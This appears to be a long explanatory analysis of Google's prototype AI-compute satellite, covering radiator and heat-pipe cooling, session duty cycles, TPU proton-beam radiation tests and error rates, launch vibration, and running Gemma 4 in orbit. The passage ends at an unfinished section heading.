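A heat pipe does the same work and weighs very little. It is a sealed tube containing a small amount of fluid, often ammonia in spacecraft, and a porous lining called a wick. The fluid evaporates at the hot end, absorbing a lot of energy. The vapor flows to the cold end, where it condenses and releases that energy. The wick then draws the liquid back to the hot end, much as a paper towel soaks up water. Moving 300 watts requires evaporating only about a quarter of a gram of ammonia each second. The pipe has no moving parts and uses no electricity, which suits a satellite that nobody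 can repair.

The satellite probably uses heat pipes, because Korolov (2026), in *Google’s first prototype satellite is going up*, names them in a summary of Google's own post. 李, in *谷歌“算力卫星”下周发射！搭乘SpaceX火箭 、每运行15分钟就要停机散热*, instead describes a purely conductive design in which the heat passes into a metal layer and then to radiating panels. The two descriptions may not differ much, since engineers usually embed heat pipes in metal plates, and "conductive" could be a loose way of saying that the satellite has no pumps.

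### How much heat a panel can radiate

At the end of the route is the radiator, a panel that faces space and emits infrared radiation. The power it emits is

P = εσAT⁴,

where *A* is the area of the radiating surface in square meters and *T* is its temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero (so 50 °C is about 323 K). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect emitter, which has a value of 1. Polished metal emits poorly, at less than 0.1, while good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

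At 50 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, a radiator emits about 555 watts per square meter from one face. A radiator that absorbed no outside heat would therefore need about 1.8 square meters to emit 1,000 watts. In practice it absorbs sunlight and the Earth's infrared radiation, which averages about 240 watts per square meter at the top of the atmosphere. The table gives rough figures for a panel at 50 °C on a satellite 550 kilometers up.

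| Where the panel faces | Heat absorbed (W/m²) | Heat lost overall (W/m²) | Area needed for 1,000 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep space, away from Sun and Earth | About 0 | 555 | 1.8 m² |
| Straight down at the night side of the Earth | 185 | 370 | 2.7 m² |
| The Sun, with a white coating that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight | 270 | 285 | 3.5 m² |
| The Sun, with a black coating that absorbs 90 percent | 1,225 | None; it gains 670 | Cannot cool |

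A suitable white paint can reflect sunlight and still radiate heat well because sunlight is mostly visible and near-infrared light, while a radiator panel at 50 °C emits at much longer wavelengths. Even so, designers try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun. The solar panels have to face the Sun, so the radiators usually go on sides of the satellite at right angles to them, or in their shade.

Real radiators also emit less heat than the formula predicts. *A Novel Deployable Radiator Architecture for High-Power Spacecraft Missions* (Marquis, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Colorado, projects that a lightweight radiator for a 50 °C spacecraft would lose 205 watts per square meter of radiating surface, compared with the ideal 555. Radiating panels always run cooler than the equipment they serve, and a thin panel cools further toward its edges. At 205 watts per square meter, 1,000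 watts would need 4.9 square meters of surface, or about 2.4 square meters of panel if both faces radiate.

The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A panel at 80 °C emits about 795 watts per square meter, 43 percent more than at 50 °C, although its absolute temperature is only 9 percent higher. Hotter radiators can therefore be smaller, as long as the electronics can stand the heat.

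### Why a session lasts about 15 minutes

If the chips produce heat faster than the radiators can shed it, the surplus warms the satellite. This is harmless for a while. How long the chips can run before they must stop depends on how fast the surplus builds up, how much material there is to absorb it, and how hot that material is allowed to get.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since Google has published none of them for the MVP. Suppose the electronics produce 1,000 watts of heat and the radiators remove 400. Over 15 minutes (900 seconds), the remaining 600 watts add up to 540 kilojoules. Warming one kilogram of aluminum by 1 °C takes about 0.9 kilojoules, so if the heat spreads evenly through 20 kilograms of aluminum, the metal warms by 30 °C, perhaps from 20 °C to 50 °C. The operator then idles the chips, and the electronics' heat output falls to 100 watts. The radiators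 still remove 400 watts, so the satellite loses a net 300 watts and takes 30 minutes to cool to its starting temperature.

A radiator loses more heat as it warms up, but this barely changes the example. With no outside heat, a radiator of 0.87 square meters would remove about 330 watts at 20 °C and 480 watts at 50 °C, an average of about 400. If the chips ran continuously, the radiator would settle at about 114 °C. The chips would be hotter than the radiator, and many data center chips have to stay below about 100 °C.

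The same calculation can be repeated with a different design. The last column of the table shows the duty cycle, the share of time the chips are running.

| Design | Running time | Cooling time | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above: 1,000 W, 0.87 m² of radiator, 20 kg of aluminum, 20 to 50 °C | 15 min | 30 min | 33% |
| Twice the radiator area | 65 min | 13 min | 83% |
| Twice the aluminum | 30 min | 61 min | 33% |
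| Hotter hardware: 40 to 70 °C | 19 min | 22 min | 46% |
| Half the power: 500 W | 131 min | 30 min | 81% |

Doubling the radiator's area helps most, and enlarging it slightly further, to 1.8 square meters, would let the chips run without a break. Extra aluminum doubles the length of a session but also doubles the wait afterward, so the chips do no more work over a day. Running the hardware hotter improves the duty cycle because the radiator emits more heat, but higher temperatures age electronics and increase the current that leaks through transistors.

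Running at half power is the easiest change, since it adds no weight. The chips would do half as much work per minute, but they would run for 81 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, so they would finish about a fifth more work in total. The real gain would probably be larger because most chips do more calculations per watt when they run slowly. 李 gives a limit of about 15 minutes at full power, and a session with a lighter load might last much longer.

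Wax can store the same amount of heat as aluminum with less mass. Paraffin absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram when it melts, so less than 3 kilograms could absorb the 540 kilojoules that would otherwise require 20 kilograms of aluminum. Engineers have used wax this way on spacecraft that produce heat in bursts. Wax would also lengthen the cooling time, because it has to freeze again before the next session. Google hasn't said whether the MVP carries any wax.

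Many combinations of radiator and mass would give 15 minutes, so the limit isn't enough to determine the MVP's design. Under the middle power estimate, for example, the whole satellite draws 1,570 watts with all four chips at full load. With the same 400 watts of cooling, it would need about 39 kilograms of aluminum to last 15 minutes.

### Heat or power?

Most accounts say that heat limits each session to 15 minutes. NPR cites "heat management constraints", and Haslam cites overheating. According to a later report, 杨 (2026), *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the chips can instead run for about 20 minutes at a time before the satellite must recharge, because its solar supply is limited.

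A power limit of that length is plausible. If the chips and other systems draw as much power as the high estimate, the panels would collect enough energy for a little under 20 minutes of full-load computing per orbit. 杨 also gives one kilowatt as the peak solar power, which supports the view that the published 1,000 watts is the panels' peak output, not their average.

Heat is still the better-supported explanation. NPR interviewed Beals, and several outlets gave the same cause around the launch, while 杨's version is second-hand. But that version came out after the first runs in orbit, so the longer session could reflect what Google learned there. The satellite may have cooled better than the ground tests predicted, which would leave the battery as the next limit. Both limits could also apply at different times, with heat ending sessions in sunlight and low charge ending those that start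 after a pass through the Earth's shadow.

### How often a session can be repeated

Google does not appear to have disclosed how long the chips must rest between sessions, and none of the press accounts gives an interval. The rest time matters as much as the length of a session. In the illustrative example, the chips could start a session every 45 minutes, which comes to 32 sessions and 8 hours of computing a day. One session per 96-minute orbit would give 15 sessions a day, or 3 hours and 45 minutes of computing, for a duty cycle of 16 percent. One session a day would give a duty cycle of about 1 percent, or only about 90 hours of computing a year.

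One session per lap is a reasonable guess at the maximum. In its probable orbit, the MVP could run its chips in sunlight, when the solar panels can supplement the battery, then cool down for the rest of the lap, including 34 minutes in shadow, when no sunlight warms the radiators. The satellite would have enough energy for this even if the chips draw a lot of power.

杨 reports that limited bandwidth to the ground also narrows the satellite's working window, which may reduce the number further. A satellite this low stays in view of any one antenna for only about ten minutes, so Google's engineers would have to fit the runs into those passes if they wanted to watch each one live. They could avoid this by uploading a batch of queries and collecting the answers later.

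### The thermal vacuum test

Korolov reports that Google tested the heat pipes and radiators together in a thermal vacuum chamber, a sealed steel vessel that reproduces the vacuum and temperatures of space. According to the caption of a photograph that Google gave to NPR, the prototype satellite itself went through the test.

In a typical test of this kind, engineers pump out the air and chill the chamber's inner walls with liquid nitrogen, often to about −180 °C. The cold walls simulate deep space because they absorb the satellite's infrared radiation and send very little back. Lamps or electric heaters supply the heat that would come from the Sun and the Earth. The engineers then run the electronics and record temperatures at many points until the readings stop changing. If the readings differ from the computer model's predictions, they correct the model and use it to predict conditions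 that the chamber can't reproduce. They also heat and cool the hardware several times, because materials expand by different amounts and a weak joint may crack.

Google has not published results from the test, such as the temperatures the chips reached or how long they took to cool. The 15-minute limit may be the closest thing to a published result. Haslam reported it six days before the launch, so it must have come from ground tests, calculations or both.

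Even a good chamber test leaves some questions open. Gravity can hold back the liquid in a heat pipe if the hot end is higher than the cold end, so engineers often keep the pipes level during a test. The pipes may perform slightly differently in orbit. A chamber also rarely reproduces the changing mix of sunlight, reflected light and darkness during each orbit. If Google has put temperature sensors along the path from the chips to the radiators, as is normal, a few weeks of readings should be enough to check its thermal model.

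### The weight of the radiators

A larger radiator would remove the 15-minute limit, but short sessions are enough to test whether the chips survive. Google most likely chose a smaller radiator to save weight. Beals, who counts the radiators among the satellite's heaviest parts, told NPR that the team is working on more efficient ways to cool the chips. Space inside the rocket may also have mattered, because radiators that don't fit on the satellite's sides have to fold out after launch, and a mechanism that unfolds can jam.

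Small satellites have seldom needed this much cooling. In a 2021 thesis, Marquis noted a lack of ready-made radiators for them and cited a US Air Force request for designs that could handle about 1,000 watts. The design in the thesis pumps liquid through 28 folding panels made of thin graphite sheets. Marquis projects that it would remove 1,400 watts and weigh 13.3 kilograms, or about 106 watts per kilogram, three times as much as similar existing systems. At that rate, a 1,000-watt radiator would weigh 9.4 kilograms, compared with about 28 kilograms for a similar existing one.

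These are projections from a computer model and a partial prototype. Such a light structure can also sway too slowly for a satellite that has to point accurately. In the first version of the design, the long row of panels would have swayed once every 50 seconds. Marquis proposed lengthening the panels and adding lightweight hinges so that the row would sway more than once every 2.5 seconds. A pumped loop also needs electricity and has moving parts that can fail, unlike a heat pipe.

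For the large satellites Google eventually wants to build, radiator weight could determine whether the idea is economical. A Starlink v2 mini, which Google's researchers use as their benchmark, weighs about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. Existing radiators like those in Marquis's comparison would add 28 kilograms per kilowatt, which is more than the entire benchmark satellite weighs per kilowatt. Even the lighter design would take up almost half of the 20.5 kilograms. Google would need even lighter radiators, or chips that can run hotter.

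It could also save weight by moving the chips closer to the radiators. EETOP's *谷歌TPU成功上天* (2026) reports that the satellite designs in Google's research paper still keep the computers, bus, radiators and solar panels separate. The paper predicts that large-scale production will lead to designs that combine computing, cooling and power, much as smartphone makers came to put most of a phone's electronics on a single chip. With the TPUs spread across the back of a radiator, the heat would travel only a short way, and the satellite could do without most of its heat pipes. At 50 °C, each 300-watt chip would need a little over half a square meter of radiating surface, so a satellite with 36 chips would need almost 20 square meters for the chips alone.

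## Radiation and launch stress

Even a chip that stays cool can fail in orbit, because fast particles from the Sun, deep space and the Earth's radiation belts pass through a satellite's walls and disturb its electronics. Satellite builders have often flown processors designed to resist radiation, but on the MVP, Google is flying the kind of chip it uses in its data centers.

### Hardened chips or ordinary ones

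Designers can harden a chip by building its transistors on a layer of insulation, so that a particle disturbs less silicon, and by using larger memory cells that hold more charge. They can also include three copies of a critical circuit and use the majority result. These measures take up room on the chip and slow it down. Few customers need such chips, so manufacturers rarely release new ones. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, runs on a hardened version of a processor from the 1990s.

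*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation hardening for affordable AI in space because hardened chips are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. Thorough testing also takes time. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Testing new technology and research on orbit*, manager John Dickinson says that a satellite like the Global Burst Detector, which looks for nuclear explosions, can take a decade or more to get from concept to launch. Engineers test each part and then the whole system. An AI chip would be obsolete after a ten-year wait. Sandia's faster approach puts new technology in space within 12 to 18 months.

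Ordinary chips are available immediately and cost far less than radiation-hardened ones, but the operator has to accept more errors and find ways to catch them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite as a precedent the Ingenuity helicopter, which traveled to Mars with Perseverance and used commercial parts. Ingenuity made 72 flights, although NASA had planned only five. A TPU is a harder case because it is much larger than Ingenuity's phone processor and has smaller transistors.

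A satellite can also mix hardened and unhardened parts. *AI Infrastructure in Space* argues that designers should decide function by function which parts need hardening. SpaceX takes a similar approach on its Starlink satellites, which use hardened versions of a control chip and a programmable chip, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. The same division would make sense on the MVP, because Google loses an answer if a TPU crashes, whereas a flight computer crash may turn the solar panels away from the Sun. Neither Google nor Planet appears to have said whether the flight computer is hardened.

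### Slow damage and single strikes

Some radiation damage builds up over months or years. Particles that cross the thin insulating layers inside a chip knock electrons loose, and some of the positive charge left behind stays trapped there. This charge changes the voltage at which transistors switch and lets current leak through those that should be off. Eventually the chip becomes unreliable or stops working.

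A chip's total ionizing dose is the energy it has absorbed from radiation, measured in rads. One rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram, and a krad is 1,000 rad. For chips, engineers usually write rad(Si), meaning the dose in silicon. A dose of 750 rad would warm silicon by only about a hundredth of a degree, but it would probably kill a person who received it all at once.

A particle can also cause an error instantly, even in a new chip. It leaves a trail of loose charge, and if the trail crosses a memory cell, a stored 1 may become a 0. This is called a bit flip, one of several kinds of instant fault known as single-event effects. Rewriting the data or restarting the computer clears most of them, but a few are dangerous. In a latch-up, the particle opens a short circuit inside the chip, and the current can burn the chip out unless something cuts the power.

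A chip absorbs radiation whether or not it is running, so its total dose grows at a fairly predictable rate. Bit flips occur at random and matter only while the chip holds data that someone needs.

### A TPU in a proton beam

Google measured both effects before launching any hardware. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a Trillium TPU (also called v6e) and its host server to the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory at the University of California, Davis. A cyclotron there, which accelerates particles along a spiral path, fired protons at the hardware with an energy of 67 million electronvolts. Protons are a sensible choice because they cause much of the radiation that reaches a well-shielded chip in the orbit Google wants to use.

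The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which hold a model's parameters. The team left the heatsinks on so that the chip could run at full power. The main heatsink would have blocked the beam from above, so they fired from below, through a millimeter of aluminum, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. These layers slowed the protons by varying amounts, so the chip received a mix of energies below 67 MeV, along with some secondary particles from collisions in the metal. Radiation-sensitive film confirmed that most of the protons got through.

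The beam's dose rate ranged from about 2 rad a minute to 1,000 rad a minute. The lowest rate was roughly 7,000 times what the team expects in orbit.

The chip ran three kinds of software during the exposure. Some programs wrote patterns to the HBM and read them back, logging any errors and continuing. Others exercised the arithmetic units and used little HBM. The most realistic test ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind Gemma and most other language models, from input to output. The arithmetic and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error so the team could record how much radiation caused it.

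The HBM's stress tests became irregular after about 2 krad, while all the other tests kept working up to 15 krad, the most that any single chip received. The team saw no permanent failure from accumulated dose. They expect a chip in orbit to absorb about 750 rad in five years, so the HBM's irregularities began at about 2.7 times the five-year dose. In Google's announcement, Beals called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard for space applications", which seems fair for the processor, since it kept working up to 20 times that dose. The HBM's margin is adequate but not large, because individual chips vary and engineers commonly want a factor of two.

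The experiment also produced rates for single-event effects. The last column of the table shows these rates per year of continuous operation in orbit, assuming the dose of 150 rad a year implied by the five-year figure.

| Event | Average dose per event | Events per year of nonstop running |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result from a TPU with no warning | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload | 7.5 to 10 |
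| HBM error that the memory detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Crash of the TPU system | About 5,000 rad | 0.03 |
| Host crash from a fault in its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |
| Host crash from a fault in its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |

The HBM error rate is based on 203 errors, so it should be accurate to within about 7 percent for those test conditions. The TPU crash rate is much less certain because, at one crash per 5 krad, even the chip that absorbed 15 krad would have crashed only about three times.

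By these figures, the host would crash more than 20 times as often as the TPU. A host running continuously in orbit would crash about once every 17 months, and its TPUs would stop working until it restarted.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that radiation would spoil about one answer in 3 million if the chip answers one query per second. This is consistent with their average of one silent error per 17 rad, since a chip receiving 150 rad a year takes about 3.6 million seconds to absorb that dose. Longer answers are more likely to be spoiled. If each one takes ten seconds, the rate rises to about one in 360,000, which is still low for simple queries.

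Google does not appear to have published another beam test of a TPU since then. The closest later work is *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), which tested a much smaller AI processor, programmed onto a commercial chip, while it ran an image-recognition network. The chip received more protons than one of Google's satellites would in 35 years. Of the nine faults, some made the system unavailable and others produced wrong outputs without warning. All nine began under a wide beam that also hit the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none under a narrow beam aimed at the processor. This suggests testing the processor alone can miss important faults, which supports Google's decision to expose the HBM and test the host as well.

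### Whether the MVP carries Trillium chips

These measurements apply to the MVP only if it carries the same kind of chip. Quintet's article on the launch and Nexithon Technologies' *Google's Project Suncatcher* (2026) both say it does, but neither gives a source. Google's statements, as the press relays them, mention four TPUs but don't specify the model. Trillium is still the most likely chip, because it is the only TPU for which Google has published radiation results, and Google would have good reason to fly the chip it had tested.

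TechCrunch described 20-minute sessions, and *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that limited power allows the satellite to run only one TPU at a time. If a Trillium chip draws about 300 watts, then one chip, the host and the rest of the satellite would need about 580 watts. The panels probably average about 650 watts over an orbit, enough to run one chip almost continuously. Either the electronics draw more than that estimate or something else, such as heat, also limits the sessions. A newer TPU that draws more power would explain the limit, but so would three idle chips that still draw power.

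A newer chip could have different error rates. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive to radiation as transistors shrank, but that this trend ended at the 5-nanometer generation.

### What one year can reveal

In a year, the MVP's chips should absorb about 150 rad, one-thirteenth of the 2 krad at which the HBM became irregular. The annual dose is an estimate from standard software for modeling radiation in space, although *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes it as something that Google observed. The estimate assumes shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, and Google has not said how much the MVP has. Even a dose five times higher, 750 rad, would be well below 2 krad. The mission can therefore show very little about wear, unless something fails much earlier than expected from the beam test.

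Single-event errors can appear at any time, so a year is long enough to observe some. The number depends on how long the chips run. The next table shows the expected number of errors, calculated by multiplying the dose the chips absorb while running by the error rates from the beam test. For silent errors, the rate is an average of one per 17 rad.

| Schedule over one year | Dose while running, all chips together | Silent errors | Uncorrectable HBM errors |
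|---|---|---|---|
| One TPU, one 20-minute session a day | 2 rad | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| One TPU, one 20-minute session per orbit | 31 rad | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Four TPUs, one 15-minute session per orbit | 94 rad | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Four TPUs, nonstop | 600 rad | 35 | 14 |

With one TPU running at a time, Google can expect about 1.8 silent errors in the year if it runs a session on every orbit, and probably none if it runs one a day. That is too few to confirm the beam test's rate with any precision. Even with a session on every orbit, there is a 16 percent chance of seeing no errors, and two errors would be consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Google could still detect a much higher rate, since ten times the rate the beam test suggests would produce about 18 errors on that schedule.

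Google could collect errors faster by running the chips when the satellite passes over South America and the South Atlantic. The Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the surface there, and satellites in low orbits pick up most of their proton dose in that region. If the MVP spent 5 percent of its time in the region and received 80 percent of its dose there, a TPU that ran during every crossing would make about seven silent errors a year. That is almost four times as many as with one session per orbit, in a quarter of the running time.

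For a commercial service, *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends software that tracks the radiation risk along the orbit and adjusts its precautions, for example by checking memory more often or running important calculations twice when the risk is high.

### Errors that memory checks miss

Computers protect memory against bit flips with error-correcting code (ECC). A common version stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, so the memory can flip it back. If two bits flip, ECC can detect the error but can't locate the bits to correct them. This kind of error, called an uncorrectable error, halted Google's tests.

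Bit flips accumulate in memory that isn't being read, so many systems regularly read all of it and repair single flips before a second one lands in the same group of bits, a process called scrubbing. Google's team could not tell how many errors the HBM had repaired during the beam test, because the HBM reports corrected errors only above a threshold set by its manufacturer.

ECC does not protect a calculation in progress. If a particle disturbs a multiplier, the chip computes a wrong number and may store it with matching check bits, so ECC detects no error. This is called silent data corruption. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw wrong results without any memory warning and concluded that most of the errors came from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory, not from the HBM.

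An operator can look for silent errors by running a calculation twice and comparing the results, but that doubles the work. For the large multiplications in a language model, another check adds only a small fraction to the work. If grid *A* times grid *B* gives grid *C*, then adding the rows of *A* into a single row and multiplying it by *B* must give the sum of the rows of *C*, apart from small rounding differences.

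IT之家's *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026) reports that Google will test the chips' stability and ability to correct errors in orbit, but doesn't say how. Google could check for errors by running queries on the satellite that it has already run on the ground, then comparing the answers. With the same settings and random choices, the model should give exactly the same answer in both places. Comparing only the words would miss some errors, because a small change to one number in the model's computation often doesn't change which word it chooses.

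Silent errors cause more trouble in training than in inference, because a wrong number can enter the model's parameters and affect the rest of training. Сизов (2026), in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*, relays TechCrunch's report that ground tests showed a minimal effect on inference and a larger problem for training. The research paper is more cautious, calling the error rate "likely acceptable for inference" and leaving training for further study.

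The number of chips makes training even harder. A cluster of 81 satellites with 36 TPUs each would have 2,916 chips. At the beam test's rates, the cluster would produce a silent error about every 20 minutes and an uncorrectable HBM error about every 53 minutes. A training run lasting weeks would need to save its progress often and detect wrong numbers before they spread. The MVP will not have this problem because it will run only one chip at a time.

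### Shielding and what the beam left out

Metal around the electronics easily stops slow particles. Protons of 2.5 to 5 MeV stop within a fraction of a millimeter, according to the small-satellite test procedure from NIPNE, Romania's national institute for nuclear physics. NIPNE's engineers have to remove a chip's resin covering before a beam of these protons can reach the silicon.

Fast protons are much harder to stop. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a 67 MeV proton can travel through 18 millimeters of aluminum. The 10 millimeters they assume would therefore stop protons of up to about 48 MeV, and stopping a 100 MeV proton would take about 37 millimeters. Some protons in the radiation belts have energies of several hundred MeV.

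Aluminum 10 millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A 40 by 40 by 20 centimeter box of it, perhaps large enough for a small server, would weigh about 17 kilograms. Doubling the thickness would add at least another 17 kilograms, and protons above about 71 MeV would still get through. Shielding can considerably slow the damage that radiation does to a chip over time, but it can't prevent single-event errors, so the software has to handle them. Existing parts of the satellite, such as its walls and the plates that carry heat away from the chips, also provide shielding.

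Chips in orbit are also hit by heavy ions, which the proton beam did not reproduce. These are nuclei heavier than helium, and they make up about 1 percent of galactic cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from outside the solar system. The charge that a particle knocks loose grows with the square of its own charge, so an iron nucleus, with 26 times the charge of a proton, leaves a trail of charge 676 times as dense at the same speed. Such a trail can flip several neighboring bits at once, which may defeat ECC, or it can set off a latch-up.

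A proton beam reproduces some of this, because a proton occasionally hits a silicon nucleus and the fragments leave short, dense trails. The heaviest cosmic rays leave denser trails, so engineers often test space electronics with heavy-ion beams as well. Google's paper reports no such test. One likely reason is that heavy ions from most accelerators can't get through a heatsink and a circuit board, and a TPU can't run at full power without its heatsink.

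Exposure to heavy ions is therefore one of the more useful parts of the flight. Heavy ions are rare, so a year without a latch-up would not prove that the chips are immune, but Google would learn about any common weakness. The flight also spreads the radiation dose over a year, whereas the beam delivered it in minutes or hours. Some electronic parts, including certain voltage regulators, suffer more damage when the same dose arrives slowly.

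### Ten minutes on a rocket

According to Rojas, who draws on Google's explainer, the satellite undergoes strong vibration and sustained acceleration of up to 10 g (ten times Earth's gravity) during the ten-minute climb to orbit. Individual components such as the TPUs can experience 50 to 100 g.

The 10 g figure must be a brief peak or a design limit. Ten minutes at a constant 10 g would bring the satellite to about 59 kilometers per second, nearly eight times its orbital speed. Reaching orbital speed in ten minutes takes an average of only about 1.3 g, plus the acceleration needed to overcome gravity and air resistance.

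Components shake harder than the satellite as a whole because parts of it resonate. A circuit board flexes at a natural frequency, and shaking it at that frequency makes the motion build up. A resonance that multiplied the load by five to ten would turn 10 g into 50 to 100 g. At 200 vibrations per second and 100 g, the middle of a board moves only about 0.6 millimeters in each direction, but a half-kilogram heatsink at 100 g pulls on its mounting as hard as a 50-kilogram weight would. Repeated flexing can also crack the small solder joints that connect a chip to its board.

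Rojas reports that Google's team tested for these loads by shaking the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch. Engineers usually bolt a satellite to a shaker and test one direction at a time. They also shake it gently before and after, because a change in its natural frequencies may mean that something has cracked or come loose. Such tests are routine for small satellites. Space Dynamics Laboratory's *Space Dynamics Lab Simulates Turbulent Ride to Space for NASA Heliophysics Mission* (2026) describes a similar campaign for six satellites that will study the Sun. On a rideshare flight, the tests also protect other customers' satellites, because any part that broke off could hit them.

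The TPUs withstood the vibration and acceleration expected at launch, according to Korolov's summary of Google's explainer. Google does not appear to have published the test levels or how long the shaking lasted.

The launch itself was a better test. IT之家 reports that in the weeks afterward, Google powered up the host and the tray of TPUs and completed early machine learning tests. The answer that Beals announced on 30 October shows that at least one TPU, its memory and the host still worked. Google has not said whether it has tried all four chips. A solder joint that cracked slightly during the launch could still fail months later, because the board expands and shrinks as the chips heat up and cool. Google can watch for this by rotating its sessions among the four TPUs.

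## Four TPUs running Gemma

### The first answers from orbit

The first answer Google released from the MVP's chips was a haiku: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core." Gemma 4, a generation of Google's open-weight models that came out in 2026, wrote it in the last week of October. Stanciuc, citing The Register, reports that the prompt asked for a haiku from the perspective of a TPU orbiting the Earth. Hüber's *Projekt Suncatcher* gives the full reply, which ended with a sparkle emoji.

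Stanciuc writes that checking the satellite's systems had taken about three weeks, and that a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch the satellite was working normally. After the haiku, the team asked for limericks about space and a report on the satellite's systems.

That last request could be the most useful of the three because engineers could check a temperature report, unlike a limerick, against measurements that the satellite sends down anyway. A language model cannot sense the temperature of the chip it runs on, so Gemma can report a real reading only if other software puts it into the prompt. Without that, Gemma would probably make up something plausible. Google does not appear to have explained how it set this up.

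Satellite operators also want something close to a system report. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes Satlyt, a company that has put a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on a satellite to explain software faults. In two of Satlyt's benchmark cases, the model condensed about 1,320 bytes of diagnostic data into a summary of fewer than 470 bytes that included a likely cause and a suggested fix.

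### The path of a query

*Google's Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's engineers sent the haiku prompt while the satellite was in contact with a ground station, and that the reply came back as the satellite flew over Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Pichai wrote on X that the team sent an instruction, started a TPU and then received the answer on the ground.

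The rest is inferred from how satellites and language models usually work. The bus's radio receives the prompt, and the flight computer passes it to the TPUs' host computer. The host copies Gemma's parameters from its storage into the TPU's HBM, unless they are already there. It also splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the TPU a number for each one.

The TPU runs all the prompt's tokens through the model together. This produces a score for each of the roughly 260,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. The host then turns the tokens back into text and sends it to the radio.

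Google almost certainly loaded the model's parameters before launch. A small Gemma 4 model takes up about 10 gigabytes. At an assumed link speed of 1 megabit per second, uploading it would take 23 hours of contact, or about 136 ten-minute passes. Google could replace the model after launch, but the upload would take more than a week even if the satellite passed over a ground station on every orbit.

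Satellite operators keep a large group of antennas on Svalbard because a satellite in a near-polar orbit comes into view there each time it circles the Earth. It is unclear whether the prompt and the haiku traveled during the same pass. They could have, since the poem is only about 75 bytes long and a TPU needs less than a second to generate it. Most of the wait would have come from starting the chip and loading the model.

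Passes may also be longer than ten minutes. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) puts the satellite at an altitude of 800 kilometers, where each pass would last about a quarter longer than at 550 kilometers and the chips would be exposed to more radiation. The article gives no source for the figure, and 800 kilometers is higher than Transporter flights usually go, so 500 to 600 kilometers still seems more likely.

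Stanciuc reports that Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, posted on X that the satellite had used stored solar energy for the run. In full sunlight, the panels could probably power one chip without the battery. The satellite may therefore have been in the Earth's shadow at the time, or Sanseviero may have meant only that all the satellite's power comes from the Sun.

### Why a small open model

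Google has said that it put Gemma 4 on the satellite but does not appear to have said which size. The family includes two small models, E2B and E4B, which can run on phones, and a much larger one with about 31 billion parameters. The "E" stands for "effective". E2B contains about 5.1 billion parameters but uses about 2.3 billion to compute each token. The rest are lookup tables, and the chip reads only a few rows of them for each token.

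Models run in orbit are usually small. Google DeepMind reports that Satlyt is testing E2B on the ground as its next onboard model. Satlyt's test computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, has 8 gigabytes of memory, and a compressed E2B takes up about half of that. This is weak evidence about the MVP, because a single TPU has several times as much memory, so Google could have flown a larger model.

A small model has advantages for a hardware test, though, because it loads quickly, fits on one chip and leaves memory free for other tests. Google can also quickly repeat the model's queries on the ground to check the answers, and this check doesn't depend on how well the model writes.

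Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two chips' outputs will match exactly only if the chips are the same type, run the same version of the software and process the same number of queries at once. Google can arrange this easily because it makes both the chip and the model.

Even at the highest speed calculated below, a 15-minute session would produce only about 1.3 megabytes of text, which the satellite could send down in about ten seconds at 1 megabit per second.

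Google has not said why it chose Gemma, an open-weight model, over its own flagship Gemini models. One practical benefit is security, because an intruder who copied the parameters from the satellite would get only what is already public. Another is that outsiders could repeat the experiment on their own computers if Google gave them the exact prompts and settings.

### Whether the model fits

The memory a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. They can compress it to 4 bits, or half a byte, but the model loses some accuracy. Satlyt uses this compression, called quantization, for its models.

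E2B therefore needs about 10 gigabytes at 16 bits, and E4B, with about 8 billion total parameters, needs about 16 gigabytes. The 31-billion-parameter model needs 62 gigabytes. The chip also has to store intermediate results for the text so far, but these take little memory for a short query.

Trillium, the chip that the MVP most likely carries, has 32 gigabytes of HBM, according to Google's specifications. The four TPUs together have 128 gigabytes, enough for any of these models, but the satellite can reportedly run only one at a time, so the model has to fit into 32. Both small models fit, and the largest fits only if compressed. Compressing it to 4 bits per parameter would be the sensible choice, because at 8 bits the parameters alone would take up 31 gigabytes.

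If the satellite carries Ironwood, the generation after Trillium, this limit does not apply. Each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, three times what the largest of these models needs at 16 bits.

### How much text a session could produce

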